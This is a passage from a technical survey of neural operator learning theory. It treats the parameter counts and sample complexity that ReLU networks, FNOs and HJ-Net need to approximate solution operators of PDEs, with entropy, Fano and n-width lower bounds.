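Many bounds in this field leave a gap between the necessary and sufficient numbers of parameters. Liu and Shen close the gap for a class of operators that depend on their input only through d numbers. A fixed linear map S sends the input set onto a cube in d dimensions, and q functions g₁, …, g_q act on the cube. A second fixed linear map turns their values into an output function. Only the g_i vary within the class, and they are bounded and satisfy a Hölder condition with exponent s ≤ 1.

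Let W be the smallest number of parameters with which ReLU networks of a fixed depth approximate the whole class to accuracy ε in the worst case. If this depth exceeds a threshold that depends on d, W is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-d/s}}{\log(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

Liu and Shen count every trainable weight and bias, including those equal to zero, and allow them to be any real numbers. The same network graph must be used for every target in the class, so the positions of nonzero weights cannot encode information about the target. The count again excludes the encoder and decoder, which here are the same for all targets.

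The lower bound uses the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension that compares the output at each input with its own threshold instead of zero. For each of the q outputs, bumps on the cube produce all patterns of values above and below the thresholds at about ε^{−d/s} points. A ReLU network of depth D with W parameters has pseudo-dimension at most of order WD log W. Hence W log W must be at least of order ε^{−d/s} when D is fixed. The upper bound comes from networks for which W log W of this order is enough.

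Each parameter thus carries about log(1/ε) bits, so these networks avoid the logarithmic loss of standard constructions. The deep networks of Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk need only ε^{−d/(2s)} parameters, but their depth grows as ε shrinks, whereas this theorem is for networks of fixed depth.

The algebraic rate requires d to be fixed. In the general version of the lower bound, ε^{−d/s} is replaced by the packing number of S(K) at a distance of order ε^{1/s}. If S is the identity on a Sobolev ball, this packing number is exponential in a power of 1/ε, and so is the number of parameters required.

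### Solution operators that a spectral solver computes

For an evolution equation, a code does not have to describe the solution operator value by value. It can describe the equation and leave the rest to a solver in the decoder. Chandramoorthy, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2026), in *From Spectral Methods to Sample Complexity Bounds for Fourier Neural Operators*, build FNOs on a similar principle. They consider equations on the d-dimensional torus of the form

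$$\partial_t u+\mathcal A u+\mathcal D(\mathcal G(u))=f .$$

The linear operator 𝒜 damps the solution and multiplies its k-th Fourier coefficient by λ_k. The operator 𝒟 is a differential operator, and 𝒢 is a nonlinear function of u. The target operator maps the initial state to the state at a fixed time. The class contains the solution operators for which a Fourier spectral method is stable and accurate. The Navier–Stokes, Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations fit this framework.

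A simple method of this type treats 𝒜 implicitly and the nonlinear term explicitly. One step of length h computes

$$\hat u^{\,n+1}_k=\frac{\hat u^{\,n}_k-h\,\hat{\mathcal D}_k\,\widehat{\mathcal G(u^n)}_k+h\hat f_k}{1+h\lambda_k}$$

for all frequencies k up to a cut-off N. An FNO can imitate the step closely. Pointwise ReLU layers approximate 𝒢(u), the Fourier multipliers apply 𝒟 and the division by 1 + hλ_k, and the bias function supplies f. Composing such blocks gives an approximation of the whole solution operator. Chandramoorthy and colleagues prove that the resulting networks approximate every operator in the class uniformly if 𝒢 is a polynomial.

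Their FNO with L layers and m channels has at most 5(2N+1)^d L m² parameters. If the initial states have a derivatives, we need N of order ε^{−1/a}, and so about ε^{−d/a} frequencies, as for a Sobolev ball. The step above is first-order accurate in time, so it must be repeated about 1/ε times. For d = a = 2 and ε = 0.01, with constants set to one, this gives N = 10, 441 frequencies and 100 steps. With one layer per step and 32 channels, the bound is 226 million parameters. If all steps shared their weights, it would be 2.3 million.

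The equation itself has a much shorter description. At the same accuracy, this description consists of 441 numbers λ_k, 441 real numbers for f and the coefficients of 𝒟 and 𝒢. If small changes in these numbers cause proportionally small changes in the solution, each number takes order log(1/ε) bits. The entropy of such a class is then at most of order ε^{−d/a} log(1/ε). However, decoding these bits means running the conventional solver that a neural operator is meant to replace.

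Chandramoorthy and colleagues also treat smooth, non-polynomial 𝒢, for which the rates are worse and depend on the smoothness of 𝒢 and the strength of the damping. The dependence on smoothness is natural, because a code for the equation must also describe an arbitrary function 𝒢.

### Hamilton–Jacobi equations

Lanthaler and Stuart's positive result concerns the equation ∂_t u + H(q, ∇u) = 0, where q is a point in d-dimensional space and H here denotes a given function, the Hamiltonian. The operator maps the initial function u₀ to the solution at time T. Their construction uses the method of characteristics, which follows the solution along moving points. A point starts at q with slope p = ∇u₀(q), and then

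$$\dot q=\nabla_pH(q,p),\qquad \dot p=-\nabla_qH(q,p),\qquad \dot u=p\cdot\nabla_pH(q,p)-H(q,p).$$

The point's final position and the total change in u depend only on the 2d numbers it started with. For d = 1 and H = p²/2, the point moves to q + Tu₀′(q), where the solution equals u₀(q) + Tu₀′(q)²/2.

Lanthaler and Stuart's model, HJ-Net, has three steps:

1. It evaluates u₀ and ∇u₀ at a set of grid points.
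2. It applies one ReLU network, which approximates the flow of the equations above, separately to the data at each grid point.
3. It reconstructs the solution from the values at the moved points by fitting local polynomials.

More grid points make the first and last steps more accurate, but the network in the second step does not need more inputs, because it approximates a function of a fixed number of variables. If the flow has r derivatives, the approximation rates for functions suggest that this network needs about ε^{−2d/r} weights. Unlike a general Lipschitz functional, the solution at any one point depends on u₀ only through its value and gradient at a single other point.

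This holds only until characteristics cross. In the one-dimensional example, neighbouring points meet when 1 + Tu₀″(q) = 0, so a bound |u₀″| ≤ C on the inputs guarantees no crossing before time 1/C. Once characteristics cross, the solution develops kinks, and following each point separately no longer gives the solution because several characteristics reach the same place. HJ-Net's guarantee of algebraic size covers only the time before the first crossing.

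## Entropy and the number of training examples

HJ-Net and the other constructions above show that small, accurate models exist for some operators. Training has to find such a model from examples, which are input-output pairs (u, G(u)). Each example may provide far less than one bit of the information that the metric entropy of a class measures.

### A 100-bit target that takes 2^99 examples to find

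Let K again be the set of functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, and let the u_j be its 2^99 members with slope 1 or −1 on each of 99 equal cells, which differ pairwise by at least 2/99 at one of the points x_i = i/99. Over each u_j we place a hat of height 1:

$$\psi_j(u)=\max\Big(1-99\max_{1\le i\le 99}|u(x_i)-u_j(x_i)|,\;0\Big).$$

At most one hat is nonzero at any input. Suppose the target is one of the 2^100 operators ψ_j and −ψ_j. Specifying it takes 100 bits, and a ReLU network with about 1,000 nonzero weights computes it exactly from the values u(x_i).

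If a method learns from fewer than 2^99 examples, some hat ψ_j is zero at every input in the data, so ψ_j and −ψ_j both give the output 0 on every example. The method returns the same model for both, and its error at u_j is at least 1 for one of them, which is no better than always returning 0. A method therefore needs at least 2^99 examples to guarantee a worst-case error below 1, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

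This obstacle does not arise in the coding theorem because the encoder has access to the entire target. A hundred well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the hat and its sign, but evaluating the target at an input gives little information, since the value is almost always 0.

### Fano's method

When the examples contain noise, a packing of the class gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose we observe y_i = G(u_i) + σE_i for i = 1, …, n, where E_i is standard Gaussian noise. Choose operators G₁, …, G_M in the class at pairwise distance at least 2s, and let the target G be G_J, with J drawn at random. If a method returns a model at distance less than s from G_J, then G_J is the closest of the M operators to that model, so we can recover J from the model.

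Let q be the probability that this guess is wrong. Before we see the data, our uncertainty about J is log₂ M bits. Afterwards, at most 1 + q log₂ M bits remain, because one bit records whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, log₂ M more bits identify J. The data must therefore provide at least (1 − q) log₂ M − 1 bits of information about J.

Gaussian noise limits this supply. If the outputs of all M operators stay within r of those of some fixed operator, one example supplies at most r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits. This follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well data distinguish two probability distributions, which for n random examples of G and G′ equals n‖G − G′‖²/(2σ²). Combining the two counts gives a form of Fano's inequality:

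$$q\;\ge\;1-\frac{\dfrac{n\,r^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

The expected error is at least qs. With r = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, an example provides at most 0.007 bits, so each bit requires at least about 140 examples.

For functions of d variables with slope at most 1, placing signed bumps of height about ε on ε^{−d} cells gives log₂ M of order ε^{−d}, with r and s both of order ε. Learning therefore requires at least on the order of σ²ε^{−(d+2)} examples, or σ²ε^{−2} noisy examples per bit. At d = 1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, with constants set to one, storing the function takes 100 bits and learning it takes 10,000 examples.

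### Lipschitz operators from noisy examples

*Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* (Adcock, Maier and Parhi, 2026) applies this method to bounded Lipschitz operators between Hilbert spaces. The paper studies the minimax risk, which is the expected L^p(μ) error of the best possible learning method on the operator in the class that is hardest for that method. The learning method may also choose the training inputs in advance or choose a distribution to draw them from.

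The input distribution μ has mean zero, and its covariance operator has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … > 0. The coordinates of a random input along the eigenvectors are independent, and after division by √λ_j their densities stay above a positive constant near zero. Gaussian distributions satisfy both conditions. The noise is either a Gaussian random function with finite variance or white noise, which adds independent errors of equal variance to the output coordinates. For white noise, the outputs must also be bounded in a smoother norm.

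The proof places hats on the first d coordinates and applies Fano's inequality. For each fixed d, the risk with m examples is at least a constant times

$$\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1/(d+2)},$$

as for Lipschitz functions of d variables. Because the input space has infinitely many coordinates, d can be as large as we like. For every q > 0 we can choose d so that 1/(d+2) < q, and so the risk cannot fall as fast as m^{−q}. No method attains an algebraic rate, however fast the eigenvalues decay.

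The eigenvalues determine how far below algebraic the rate is. A hat in coordinate j can only be about √λ_j wide, and the Lipschitz condition forces narrow hats to be low. If the spectrum decays quickly, the bound for a large d is informative only at a very large m. For λ_j = exp(−τj^ω) with ω ≥ 1, Adcock and colleagues prove that the risk behaves like

$$\exp\!\big(-C(\log m)^{\omega/(\omega+1)}\big),$$

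with upper and lower bounds that differ only in the constants. With ω = C = 1, a million examples give an error of 0.024 and a trillion give 0.005. More derivatives do not help. The same bounds hold, up to constants, for operators with any finite number of Hölder-continuous derivatives.

For λ_j = j^{−τ} with τ > 1, their upper bound is of order (log m/log log m)^{−(τ−1)/2}, but their lower bound is exp(−C√(log m)), which is far smaller. They conjecture that the true rate is (log m)^{−τ/2}. Exact examples already give a much better lower bound.

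### Exact examples and n-widths

Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar (2024), in *Data Complexity Estimates for Operator Learning*, study how accurately an operator can be recovered from n numbers without noise. The sampling n-width of a class is the smallest worst-case error over the class that any method can achieve from n exact values of the target. The continuous n-width allows any n real numbers that depend continuously on the target, as in the theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli. Both definitions allow an arbitrary decoder.

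For functions on the d-dimensional cube with k bounded derivatives, both widths are at least of order n^{−k/d}. The usual proof gives a constant that shrinks exponentially in d, which would make the bound useless for operators. Kovachki and colleagues widen the flat tops of the bumps as d grows, so the constant shrinks only like a power of d. They then place the cube inside the input set and let d grow like log n, which turns n^{−k/d} into a constant. If the input set contains cubes of every dimension d with sides of order d^{−α}, operators with k bounded derivatives have widths of at least

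$$c\,(\log n)^{-(\alpha+1)k}$$

in the worst-case norm. Reaching accuracy ε thus takes exponentially many examples for every finite k.

A method with worst-case error at most ε on the class Lip₁(K) must evaluate the target at a point under every hat, so it needs at least M(K; 2h) exact examples for every h with ε < h ≤ 1. Conversely, M(K; ε) examples are enough if the method returns the value at the nearest known input. The number of examples needed is close to the number of bits the class requires, because each independent hat has to be both stored and observed. When K is a Sobolev ball, the worst-case error with n examples is at least of order (log n)^{−s/d}. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that trained ReLU networks attain the same exponent on average, up to log log n factors, for inputs whose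 first s derivatives are bounded.

For Gaussian inputs with √λ_j = j^{−α}, the average error also falls only logarithmically in the number of examples n. The proof reuses the capped bumps from the entropy bound for the average error, now on at least 2n cells, and leaves out every cell that contains an example. The resulting operator and its negative are both zero at every example, so the data can't distinguish them, and any method's error on one of them is at least the average size of the bumps. This size is at least of order d^{−(α+1)}(2n)^{−1/d}, which is of order (log n)^{−(α+1)} when d ≈ ln(2n).

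Noise cannot make learning easier, since a method with exact data could add the noise itself. Brugiapaglia and colleagues use this observation to transfer lower bounds from exact to noisy examples. With τ = 2α, the noisy risk is therefore at least of order (log m)^{−(τ/2+1)}. The conjectured exponent τ/2 lies between the lower bound's τ/2 + 1 and the upper bound's (τ − 1)/2.

### Holomorphic operators

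The entropy of holomorphic operators is only of order about ε^{−1/κ}, with κ = min{α − 1/2, β} as before. A noisy example supplies about ε²/σ² bits, so Fano's method suggests that the best error satisfies

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\approx\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\approx\Big(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+1)}.$$

Hoang and colleagues prove that the root mean squared error has this rate in n, up to a small loss, for random inputs and white noise. The lower bound holds even for affine operators. With σ and all constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.01 in the Darcy example with κ close to 1 takes about 100 polynomial coefficients but a million examples. The best possible rate for the worst-case error is not known exactly. With α = 2 and very smooth outputs, it lies between n^{−1/4} and n^{−1/5}.

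Neural networks can attain algebraic rates too. *Statistical Learning Theory for Neural Operators* (Reinhardt, Wang and Zech, 2026) bounds the error of the network that best fits the data in terms of the metric entropy of the network class and how well that class approximates the target. A larger class approximates better but needs more examples to identify one member. Balancing these two effects for Darcy flow on the d-dimensional torus, where the coefficients have s derivatives, gives a mean squared error of order n^{−(2s+2−3d)/(2s+2−d)}, again up to a small loss. For d = 2 and s = 5 this is n^{−3/5}.

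### When few parameters imply few examples

The 100-bit target needs 2^99 examples only if the error must be small at every input. Suppose instead that the examples are random draws from a distribution μ, and that the model may be wrong on one per cent of inputs drawn from μ. Any candidate that differs from the target on more than one per cent of inputs agrees with it on 7,400 random examples with probability at most 0.99^7400 ≈ 5 × 10^−33. There are 2^100 candidates, so the probability that at least one of these inaccurate candidates fits all the data is below 0.7 per cent. A method can therefore return any operator in the class that fits the data. Missing the target's hat adds little error if μ rarely produces inputs under it, and otherwise the examples almost certainly include some of those inputs.

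In general, a class with B bits needs on the order of B/δ random examples to be wrong on at most a share δ of the inputs. Kovachki and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that efficiency in parameters implies efficiency in data. They consider operators that FNOs approximate with worst-case error at most m^{−γ} on a compact set, for every m. Here m bounds the depth, the number of channels and the d-th power of the frequency cut-off, and the weights are at most e^m. The entropy of these FNOs at accuracy ε is at most of order m⁷ log(m/ε). Choosing the FNO with the smallest average squared error on n random examples then gives a root mean squared error of at most order

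$$n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+16)}.$$

Under suitable conditions, the solution operators of Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations satisfy such an approximation bound for some γ. The guaranteed error then decays algebraically in the number of examples, but slowly. With constants set to one, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 10^8 examples for γ = 8 and 10^36 for γ = 1.

### The theory-to-practice gap

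A polynomial with n coefficients can typically be fitted from about n function values without worsening the approximation rate, but networks do not have this property. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) studies targets that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights approximate to within n^{−α}. However large α is, no method can recover all of these targets from N exact values at a rate much better than N^{−1/p} in the L^p norm.

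The proof uses a gap between the sample points. Each of the N points in the d-dimensional cube is the center of a smaller cube with sides of length ½N^{−1/d}. Together these smaller cubes cover at most half of the volume, so a random point y lies outside all of them with probability at least 1/2. A small ReLU network can compute a bump near y that vanishes at every sample point, so the bump and its negative produce the same data. A bump of height 1 occupies about 1/N of the volume, so its L^p norm is of order N^{−1/p}.

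The definition of the class limits the weights to magnitude 1, so a small network cannot compute a steep bump of full height. Lowering the bump weakens the bound, and the best possible exponent is at most

$$\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell^*/2\rfloor},$$

where ℓ* is the largest depth allowed. In high dimensions N^{−1/d} is close to 1, so the bump need not be steep and the correction disappears. For operators, d can be arbitrarily large, and Grohs and colleagues obtain the bound 1/p for DeepONets and for neural operators that include the FNO. In the worst-case norm no algebraic rate is possible. To guarantee a root mean squared error ten times smaller over the whole class, a method therefore needs about a hundred times as many examples, however few weights the better model adds.

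For the FNO classes above, Brugiapaglia and colleagues combine the two results to show that the best exponent for the root mean squared error lies between γ/(2γ+16) and 1/2. Its exact value for finite γ is unknown.

Holomorphic operators can be learned at a rate faster than n^{−1/2} if the examples are exact, because a holomorphic operator cannot form an isolated bump. According to Brugiapaglia and colleagues, the best rate is n^{−(1/b−1/2)} up to logarithms, where b < 1 is smaller when the influence of later input coordinates decays faster. In the networks that attain this rate, only the last layer is trained freely, and the earlier layers' weights are selected from a finite list of weights that encode polynomials. It is an open question whether ordinary training of all layers can beat n^{−1/2} on exact data, even for functions of finitely many variables.
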